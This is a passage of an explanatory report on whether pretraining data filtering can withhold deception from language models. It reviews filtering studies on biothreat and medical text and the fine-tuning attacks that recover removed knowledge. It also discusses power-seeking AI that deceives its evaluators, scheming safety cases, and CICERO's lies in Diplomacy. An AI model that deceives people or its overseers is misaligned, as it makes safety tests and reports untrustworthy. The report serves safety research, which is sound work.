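# Why pretraining data filtering cannot easily withhold deception and strategic reasoning

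## What pretraining data filtering is and why anyone would aim it at deception

Pretraining data filtering controls what a large language model learns by removing unwanted text from its training corpus before training. Developers have long used it to remove duplicates, junk pages and toxic language. Since 2025, research teams have also used it to keep models from learning about dangerous biology and, as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, medicine. A few researchers now propose using it to remove examples of deception. They hope that a model trained without such examples would be bad at misleading people, or disinclined to try.

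### How text becomes ability

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise over an enormous collection of text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call the remaining error the loss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model of 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents, or some 500 billion tokens, and then on a further 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

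A model learns some arithmetic during pretraining, without anyone setting out to teach it, because arithmetic helps it predict the last line of a sum. It picks up grammar, geography and some idea of how people behave in the same way. Very little text can be enough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which Radford and others trained in 2019 on English documents. Some of these documents quoted occasional French phrases, and from those the model learned enough that its developers could get basic French out of it.

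Post-training is everything after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning. Developers use it to turn the raw predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. But Rathi and Radford think post-training mostly draws out or hides abilities the model already gained in pretraining. A clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. Filtering is meant to stop the ability from forming in the first place.

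### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to biological weapons, and kept 6,178 of the terms. They flagged any document that contained two or more of them. About 92% of the web documents passed this check and went into the corpus without further checks.

A keyword list can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a news story about a vaccine. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues therefore passed suspect documents to a classifier, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier scores each text between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be target text, meaning text the filter is supposed to remove. The filter then removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The team set theirs very low, at 0.0105, in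 line with their general policy of removing too much rather than too little. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of target text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that is target text. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, of which 50 are target text, and a filter removes 80 documents, of which 40 are target text. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the threshold is lowered so that the filter removes 200 documents, of which 49 are target text, recall rises to 98% and precision falls to about 25%. The filter now catches nine more target documents but also removes 111 more harmless ones.

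These invented figures are close to real ones. The biology keyword list had a recall of about 98% in testing. Its precision was 58% on a test set built from scientific papers, and fell to 44% when the team added ordinary web pages that the list had flagged.

Low precision matters less when the developer has harmless text to spare. Rathi and Radford argue for aggressive thresholds, at least for developers with plenty of computing power, because a harsh filter leaves almost no target text, while a large model can still learn harmless subjects from the harmless text that remains. They also found that the harshest filters made their models worse across the board. One way to reduce the loss of harmless text is to filter single tokens, as their filter can, and leave the rest of the document alone. This would suit a case like the stray French in GPT-2's corpus.

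Filtering depends on good labels. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with a language model. A large model working from written instructions did best on this synthetic test. But when the team added it as a second step in filtering a real corpus, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly *better* on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a prompt. They could detect the failure only because they had trained paired models that differed only in whether their corpus had been filtered.

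### Knowledge, capability and propensity

A developer who wants a model "without deception" could mean several things, and much of the disagreement about filtering comes from running them together.

Knowledge is the specific facts or procedures a model can state or apply, such as the fact that a honeypot is a test that looks like a real opportunity to misbehave. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, such as keeping a false story consistent through twenty questions. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. A model that can keep up a false story might never tell one unless asked.

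*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that fits this usage, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that standard, a model that never lies during testing may still be very good at lying.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success at a task is

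P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency and A is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1. Success is likely only when the tendency lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Someone deciding whether to take a bet can go wrong by being too timid or too reckless, and the formula has room for both. One of their illustrations is a system with high communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion. They offer this as an example and did not test it. The propensities they measured were a preference for red or blue, risk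 aversion, extraversion, and readiness to pronounce on things one doesn't know.

A model that scores poorly on a test of deception may lack the ability to deceive, or it may have the ability but not the inclination. Only a lack of ability is very reassuring if later training or a malicious user pushes the model toward deception.

Filters act most directly on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is why filtering worked for biology when other teams' attempts to filter out toxic language had disappointed. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related limitation of their own method. Their classifier looks for text *about* medicine as a proxy for text that makes a model *better at* medicine, so it may miss some influential text.

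Deception fits this scheme poorly because a model needs few special facts to mislead someone. It needs some idea of what the other party believes and the ability to choose words that will change that belief. Success with virology is therefore weaker evidence about deception than it first appears.

### Why a developer would want a model that cannot deceive

The safety motive comes from arguments that AI systems might seek power against their developers' wishes. Carlsmith (2021) gives one of the more careful versions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, social manipulation, and political and military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that the model is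 good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans. If such a system had the wrong objectives, it would by default have a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at roughly 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

Deception matters to the argument because it makes tests unreliable. A bridge does not try to look sturdier than it is, but a system with strategic awareness might behave well under evaluation because good behaviour gets it deployed. If it is better at deceiving than its evaluators are at detecting deception, they learn very little from a clean result. If it could not mislead them, the tests would be informative again, even if its objectives were still wrong.

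Carlsmith discusses limiting capabilities as one way to keep such systems in check. A system good at some branch of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than one good at all of them, and about as useful for curing cancer. He doubts the approach would last, since developers have strong incentives to build more capable and more general systems.

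Developers have already used inability as a safety argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how a developer can argue that a model is safe solely because it lacks the capability to reason its way through scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind made such a case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique by outside reviewers, credits the company with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good.

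The reviewers also found weaknesses, and two of them bear on filtering. The first is that the developer had not built the inability in. Gemini 2.5 Pro just wasn't good enough at stealth and deception yet, and some of the traits that underlie them also make a product more useful, so the developer was undermining its own argument by improving the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which restates the argument for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, anticipates that any future version of the argument would have to do without the claim of inability. Filtering is appealing here because, if it worked, a developer could deliberately make a model unable to deceive and keep it that way while its other abilities grew.

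The other weakness would remain even then, because severe harm doesn't always require deception. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. A model that could not mislead anyone would be safer whatever its aims, but it could still cause severe harm.

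### Who has proposed it

Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the broadest proposal. An existing language model would score every text in a corpus for deceptiveness, power-seeking or other traits the developer wants to avoid. The developer would remove text that scored above a high threshold, and the language model would rewrite text between that threshold and a lower one to promote honesty. Clarke hypothesised that models trained on the result would be "inherently less capable of undesirable behaviors". He estimated that the scoring would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. The post was his final project for a course, and he trained no model to test the idea. He conceded that a model trained on such a corpus might be worse at detecting deception.

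Chen and colleagues suggested a much narrower filter at the end of their post on weapons. It would remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception, sabotage or reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), along with documents that encourage such behaviour. The worry is that a model could act on a strategy from its training data even when nothing in the prompt mentions it. They wrote that filtering might make models "less capable of such behaviors, and less inclined to engage in them". Those are separate effects, one on capability and one on propensity, and filtering could easily produce one without the other.

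Rathi and Radford list several possible targets for filtering: text that shapes a model's general character, stories about misaligned AI that a model might come to imitate, and technical material on how developers test and monitor models. Their results concern medicine, but they write, "We hypothesize that our results likely extend to these domains." The hypothesis is most plausible for the technical material, since facts about honeypots and monitoring are knowledge, much like facts about drugs. It is least certain for character and stories, where the aim is to change how a model tends to behave.

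None of these three works tested a filter for deception on a trained model, so the proposals are still hypotheses. Judging them requires answering four questions. How can deceptive or strategic text be defined precisely enough for a classifier to learn it? How much of the corpus would a filter remove if it caught nearly all of that text? Which useful abilities, such as spotting lies, would the model lose as a result? And how much ability to deceive would remain after the model had learned from the rest of the text, gone through post-training, and met a situation in which misleading someone would be advantageous?

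## What filtering has achieved with biothreat and medical text

Most of the evidence that filtering works comes from subjects that have little to do with deception. Four studies trained language models from scratch on filtered text and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. Two targeted knowledge relevant to weapons, and the other two used medicine as a stand-in. Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the target subject in all four studies. The size of the reduction varied, and the studies seem to differ greatly on how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

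### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models had the same architecture and amount of training, and differed only in their training text. The strictest filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that it rated harmless, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96%.

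The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover topics close to biological weapons, but the answers are harmless in themselves. For one question, the model must pick the viral vector that can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

A model can score well above chance on this test without knowing any virology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team set those aside and kept the other 868. They also built a harder version with 1,076 questions. They scored it by measuring the probability the model assigned to each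 answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the other options, and taking the most probable answer as its choice.

| Model | Accuracy with the options in view (guessable questions removed) | Accuracy with each answer judged alone | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Milder filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

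The strictly filtered model did no better than chance when each answer was judged alone, but it kept some of its advantage over chance when it could see the options. The drop doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions, because extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents improved both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points and left the gap between them unchanged.

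Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, which sounds like a similar success. In fact accuracy on their weapons questions, also from WMDP, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or less than three questions in a hundred. The larger figure comes from subtracting what guessing would achieve:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a reduction of about 33%. Measuring from chance is sensible because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. But when the unfiltered model is barely better than chance, a small change in accuracy becomes a large percentage. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41%.

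The same formula, applied to the strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues, gives a reduction of about 42% when the model sees the answer options and a total loss when each answer is judged alone. Their unfiltered model also scored higher to begin with. Both models that Chen and colleagues trained scored below the 46% available on WMDP's biology section by always picking the longest answer. The reduction Chen and colleagues found is real but modest. Their filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to show a pattern.

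Rathi and Radford filtered medical text because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted their models to be bad at medicine but still good at biology. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked health questions like those people type into a search engine, models whose training data was filtered token by token gave answers that a grading model judged far less coherent and at least ten times less correct. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models still used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always wrongly.

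### Cutting tokens, and living with bad labels

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. In the first, the model still reads a medical token as context, but its prediction of that token doesn't count toward the training loss. The second, harsher method replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it.

One experiment compared token filtering with removing whole documents by training models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which between 3% and 50% of the tokens had been cut. When both approaches reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

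They express the effect as a compute slowdown, the number of times more compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss on the target domain. They estimated it by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model trained with the placeholder, this was about one seven-thousandth of the compute actually spent, which they report as a 7000-fold slowdown. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

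The 7000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%, a 7000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 1.5 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 1.2 times as high. The exact figure is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line well past the smallest model in the series. Compute for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model, at 61 million parameters, took about 1/870 of the compute of the largest. A safer conclusion is that token filtering raised the loss on medical text much more than document filtering did.

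This filtering depends on a classifier that can tell medical tokens from others. To make their training labels, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and they picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They trained a small classifier on these labels, and it disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

How much do such errors matter? To find out, they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models on the result. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each decision flips with probability r, the new error rate is

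1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the filter's decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this one made filtering much less effective. Further errors mattered less because most of the benefit was already gone.

A developer with a poor classifier can use the aggressive filtering thresholds that Rathi and Radford recommend. They tested these on models of up to 521 million parameters and found that, as the models grew, harsher filtering came closer to making them bad at medicine but good at everything else. This approach works only if the classifier still ranks target text above harmless text most of the time.

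They also found that labels could be crude. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens than classifiers trained on labels for each token. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels could even outperform the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak one that produced its labels.

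These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a less clearly defined subject, but random errors do less harm than systematic ones. When errors are random, the filter still removes some of the text on any given medical topic. A classifier for deception might consistently miss one kind of deception, such as misleading accounts made up entirely of true statements, and leave every example of it in the corpus.

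### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further. Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to restore a removed capability. Methods that remove knowledge after pretraining have low tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have been enough to undo them.

The team fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 scientific papers that come with WMDP as examples of target text, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also left their biothreat scores unchanged, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal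 response to harmful text.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report what looks like the opposite result. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then they fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each matched an unfiltered model at predicting unseen PubMed text. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, equivalent to fewer than twenty papers of the length O'Brien and colleagues used.

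Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering by adding gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the next token less probable. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one such suppression step on text from the most clearly medical documents they had removed, which added about 2% to the compute. The table gives the fine-tuning, in millions of tokens, that each model needed to match an unfiltered model on PubMed text. "Unlearning" here means a method that scrambles a filtered model's representations of medical text after pretraining.

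| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression hardly changed the model's loss on general text, though it hurt biology a little more than filtering alone did. It multiplied the required fine-tuning by about 20, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi state that their attack overcame every method they tried.

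One filtered model resists 305 million tokens and another fails after a three-thousandth of that, but both results can be true because the two studies measured different things.

O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical prose, much of which is predictable without any facts because abstracts open in similar ways and papers reuse the same phrases. A filtered model could learn these patterns from a few papers, while the unfiltered model it has to match learned from web pages and gets no training on PubMed. After training on twenty papers, the filtered model would still know very few of the facts that an exam on the whole subject might cover.

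Glarou and Jaggi's data support this reading. They continued the attack on their two largest model sizes long after the models had reached an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse than the only filtered ones at predicting the right answers to medical exam questions. A model can evidently match an unfiltered one on PubMed text and still have less medical knowledge.

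Model size probably explains less of the gap between the two studies. The largest model in *DETER* learned from about 20 billion tokens, so its unfiltered version knew little medicine and was easy to match. When fine-tuning is measured as a share of pretraining, the gap shrinks from a factor of about 3,000 to about 110. But within *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly less fine-tuning than smaller ones, and Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. If those trends held up to 6.9 billion parameters, O'Brien and colleagues' models should have been easier to restore than those in *DETER*.

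The filters differed too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a narrow set of topics with a keyword list that caught about 98% of the target text. Glarou and Jaggi tried to remove the whole of medicine but deliberately kept psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and wellness, so their filtered models were still trained on a lot of text close to the target. Glarou and Jaggi's attack was also stronger in one respect, because they searched for the learning rate and schedule that would restore each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks as well, but warn that other attacks would probably recover more.

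Nobody has applied both measures to the same models, though it would not be hard, because O'Brien and colleagues have published theirs. Until someone does, the most reasonable conclusion is that filtering makes specific facts hard to restore but does much less to stop a model from regaining general fluency in a subject. Rathi and Radford's results fit this conclusion. They also measured loss on PubMed text and found that their largest model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to recover after document filtering as after unlearning. Replacing individual tokens with a placeholder raised the ratio to 13.

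This distinction will matter for deception, which looks more like a fluency than a body of facts.

### Facts supplied in the prompt, and other gaps

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy for a non-expert who could see the abstract and hard for one who couldn't. They tested their models on the questions with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models, but they could still read and use facts supplied to them.

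Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so O'Brien and colleagues combined it with filtering. The combination resisted fine-tuning alone and an abstract alone, but no model resisted both together. They point out that someone who can search for the facts could often read them without the model's help. They also suggest that, because filtered models can still use information they are given, a developer who keeps a model on its own servers could attach a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

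That kind of control works because the developer decides who gets the missing facts. It is hard to see an equivalent for deception, since a model would usually get what it needs to know about the person it is misleading from the conversation or the task.

The studies also leave doubts about how well filtering would work on larger models. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues answered 53% of all the WMDP biology questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size, answered 72%. Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could stop improving with scale and start to get worse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter or appeared in its prompt. They think filtering would still help even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, and a monitor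 could read the reasoning.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) provides one hint from a commercial developer's more capable model. It compares gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI released publicly, with the company's o4-mini. The two have similar general abilities, but OpenAI had reduced the share of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss and not in the same way for o4-mini. Despite this reduction, gpt-oss was not worse at biology for its level of ability. The comparison can't settle much, because these are not paired models and reducing a subject is a weaker step than removing it, but it suggests that the clean results from small models may not carry over easily to more capable ones.

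Filtering may also fail to withhold capabilities from biological foundation models, which train on sequences such as DNA or proteins rather than ordinary prose. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether these models can still model harmful sequences, predict the effects of mutations and predict virulence after developers have filtered their training data. It finds that attackers may be able to recover the harmful capabilities by fine-tuning, or by probing, which means reading information from a model's internal activity. A plausible explanation is that living things are related, so the sequences left in the corpus share many regularities with the ones the filter removed, and a model can infer part of the missing information from them.

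### Why biology and medicine were good targets

Virology texts use words that rarely appear elsewhere. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues includes "phlebovirus", "hemadsorption" and "canarypox virus", and the team kept a term only if it was common enough in target papers compared with general biology papers. Medical text is harder to identify by its words because everyone talks about their body. Glarou and Jaggi therefore gave a language model a written list of what counts as medical and told it to judge a document by its subject, not its vocabulary. The list included symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, which a reader can recognize without considering what the writer was trying to achieve. On 300 documents that they had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

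Dangerous biology also makes up very little of the web. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only the documents that their classifier scored above 0.5, they removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. To be safe, they could remove nine times as many and still keep more than 90% of the corpus.

The missing facts were also hard to guess, since a model can't work out from history or physics which viral vector works in which cells. Where a model could reach the answer without the facts, filtering still left it well above chance. On the 405 questions that other models had answered from the options alone, the strict filter cut accuracy from 73% to 49% and the milder one cut it to 57%, about twice what guessing would give. The same team also trained filtered models on false biology documents to reduce their knowledge further, but this often raised their scores. The team suspects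 that text resembling biology, even when its contents were wrong, taught the models enough about the subject to exploit patterns in the test. Models can evidently learn something about a domain from text that contains none of its facts.

Filters can remove biothreat or medical text while mostly sparing related subjects. General biology knowledge survived in all four studies, with some damage. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance on natural science declined first. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss on biology exam answers by 0.44 but on general exam answers by only 0.03. The damage is smaller in subjects less related to the filtered one, and developers can see where it stops.

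Researchers could measure the effect of filtering with existing tests, WMDP for biothreat knowledge and licensing exams for medicine. Even so, Rathi and Radford found that 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on the medical benchmarks. They switched to educational web pages, because a test can show that filtering removed knowledge only if a model trained without filtering has that knowledge.

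The ready-made test, WMDP, also made the filter in *Deep Ignorance* look more effective, because the team drew its keywords from the same collection of papers that WMDP's makers had used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to define dangerous knowledge and instead took performance on WMDP as their target. Someone filtering for deception would have to define what to remove before building anything.

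Finally, the removed text was expensive to replace. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two processors, which almost any serious attacker could afford. But O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and find experts, to collect good training text. They think this could be the real obstacle, although they did not measure how the quality of the text affects the attack. Examples of people misleading each other are much easier to find, since many novels contain them.

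Glarou and Jaggi define a target capability as one "whose acquisition requires exposure to data from a target domain". Virology easily meets this definition, and O'Brien and colleagues limit their claims to precise knowledge of this sort. The main dispute is whether deception meets it. If a model can learn to mislead people from text that no reasonable classifier would flag, a filter has no target domain to remove.

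## Deciding which text counts as deception or strategy

The people or language models that label training examples for a deception filter need written instructions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues could start from papers that experts had already sorted. Those instructions have to define deception, and the available definitions conflict even on ordinary cases.

### Definitions of deception

The dictionary definition of "deceive", to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. It would include white paper that looks red under a red lamp, and anyone who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition in philosophy also requires a state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

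Lying differs from deceiving. A liar tells another person something she believes is false, intending that person to believe it. She has lied even if nobody believes her, but then she hasn't deceived anyone. People can also deceive without lying. Kant's example is packing a bag as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

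Suppose a web page contains only John's question and Mary's answer. No labeller could tell that Mary was misleading him, because the fact that makes her answer deceptive is not in the text. The same problem arises with phishing, in which a criminal poses as a bank or employer to obtain passwords. A criminal's message about a locked account can match a real bank's notice word for word, so a classifier given only the text has to give both the same score.

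Philosophers also disagree about whether withholding information is deception. Some say it is deception to hide part of a newspaper so that someone won't learn about an earthquake abroad. Others reply that not knowing something, such as the capital of Estonia, differs from having a false belief about it, such as that the capital is Riga. In a middle position reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. A labeller who followed the broadest of these views would have to flag a story about a doctor keeping a patient's secret.

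A further problem for AI researchers is that it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its cases is CICERO, an AI system that the technology company Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. After CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO counts as deceptive under this definition, whether or not it intended anything, because its messages regularly produced false beliefs that helped it win.

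In a survey also titled *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) base their definition on the study of animal signals. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts rationally on that belief, and by doing so benefits the sender or might benefit it later.

Whether repeating the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis counts as deception depends on which of these definitions is used. Someone who believes the claim and posts it online has not deceived anyone in the traditional sense. Park and colleagues would call a language model deceptive if it kept repeating the claim because its training rewarded imitating such posts, since they include the imitation of common misconceptions among their examples. Chen, Fang and colleagues would do so only if the false belief also led people to act in a way that benefited the model.

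The two definitions designed for AI suit models because researchers can question a model thousands of times. Chen, Fang and colleagues distinguish deception from ordinary error by checking whether a false output recurs in similar situations, becomes more likely when it benefits the model, and changes what the receiver does. Researchers can't run these checks on a single web page.

These definitions would not settle how a filter should treat fiction either. An actor who speaks Iago's lines in *Othello* isn't trying to make the audience believe them, so a performance deceives nobody under the traditional definition. But the play shows in detail how one man ruins another by insinuation, and a model might learn from it. A filter has to classify documents by what a model could learn from them, but all these definitions classify acts.

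### Strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning is easier to define than deception. It means choosing an action by predicting how other agents with their own aims will respond. *Game Theory and Strategic Interaction*, an encyclopedia article, describes a game as a situation in which two or more players choose between options, each seeking the best possible payoff, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. To choose well, a player therefore has to predict what the others will do. Their choices depend partly on what they believe, and *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, by Pacuit and Roy, describes a branch of game theory that studies how players' beliefs influence their choices.

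Strategic reasoning need not involve deception, or even conflict. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd reason strategically when each guesses where the other will wait. Chess players have opposed interests, but they both see the whole board.

A bluff in poker is both strategic and deceptive, and a short calculation shows how little of the reasoning is peculiar to deceit. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 50 to win a pot of 100, and always loses if the opponent stays in. If the opponent folds with probability q, the player's average gain is

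100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50,

so the bluff pays if the opponent folds more than a third of the time. Now suppose a builder can spend 50 on preparing a bid for a contract worth 150, and will win it only if a larger rival stays out. If the rival stays out with probability q, the builder's average gain is also 150q − 50. The builder misleads nobody, but a model that had learned to reason about rivals from construction bids could do the poker player's sum.

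### The skills behind a successful deception

CICERO's conduct in another game shows what competent deception involves. Diplomacy players make and break alliances as they compete for territory. Park and colleagues found in the game transcripts that CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

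Chen, Fang and colleagues sort the capabilities needed for deception into perception, planning and performing. Splitting these into five narrower skills makes it easier to see what else each one is useful for.

The first is belief modelling, which means representing what another agent believes, including its false beliefs. The plot against England depended on England's false belief that France was protecting the North Sea. A teacher uses the same skill to diagnose a misunderstanding. To correct a pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the teacher first has to work out that the pupil is adding the numerators and then the denominators.

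A deceiver also has to predict how the victim will respond to the false belief. The promise would have achieved nothing unless England relaxed its guard. A doctor who must persuade a patient to stop driving makes the same kind of prediction when she considers which explanation the patient is likely to accept.

Planning involves putting steps in an order that works. The promise to England had to come before the attack. In an honest negotiation, a mediator might begin with the easiest issue so that the two sides build some trust before they discuss money.

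The plot would also have failed if England had learned of the agreement with Germany, so CICERO had to withhold information. Lawyers withhold information whenever they keep a client's confidence. A buyer in a negotiation can do so without saying anything false, by declining to name the highest price she would pay.

Finally, the messages to England had to be consistent with one another, even though they contradicted what CICERO told Germany. A truthful assistant also needs consistency. In a long conversation about a faulty computer, it has to remember which repairs it has suggested and what the user reported about each one.

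A labeller could reasonably flag text that teaches know-how specific to deception, such as which pretexts people fall for or how to make a forged letter look official. But the five general skills have too many honest uses for a labeller to flag every text that involves them.

### Three possible targets

Labellers' instructions could describe a narrow, a middle or a broad target.

A narrow filter would target instructions for deceiving, including scripts and templates to use on a victim. Anthropic's researchers have proposed removing AI papers on effective strategies for scheming, a proposal that mostly fits this narrow target.

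The middle target is any depiction of deceit, whether in fiction, history or news, and whether or not the writer approves of it. Clarke's plan to score every text for deceptiveness probably comes closest to this, although much would depend on what the scoring model would count as deceptive.

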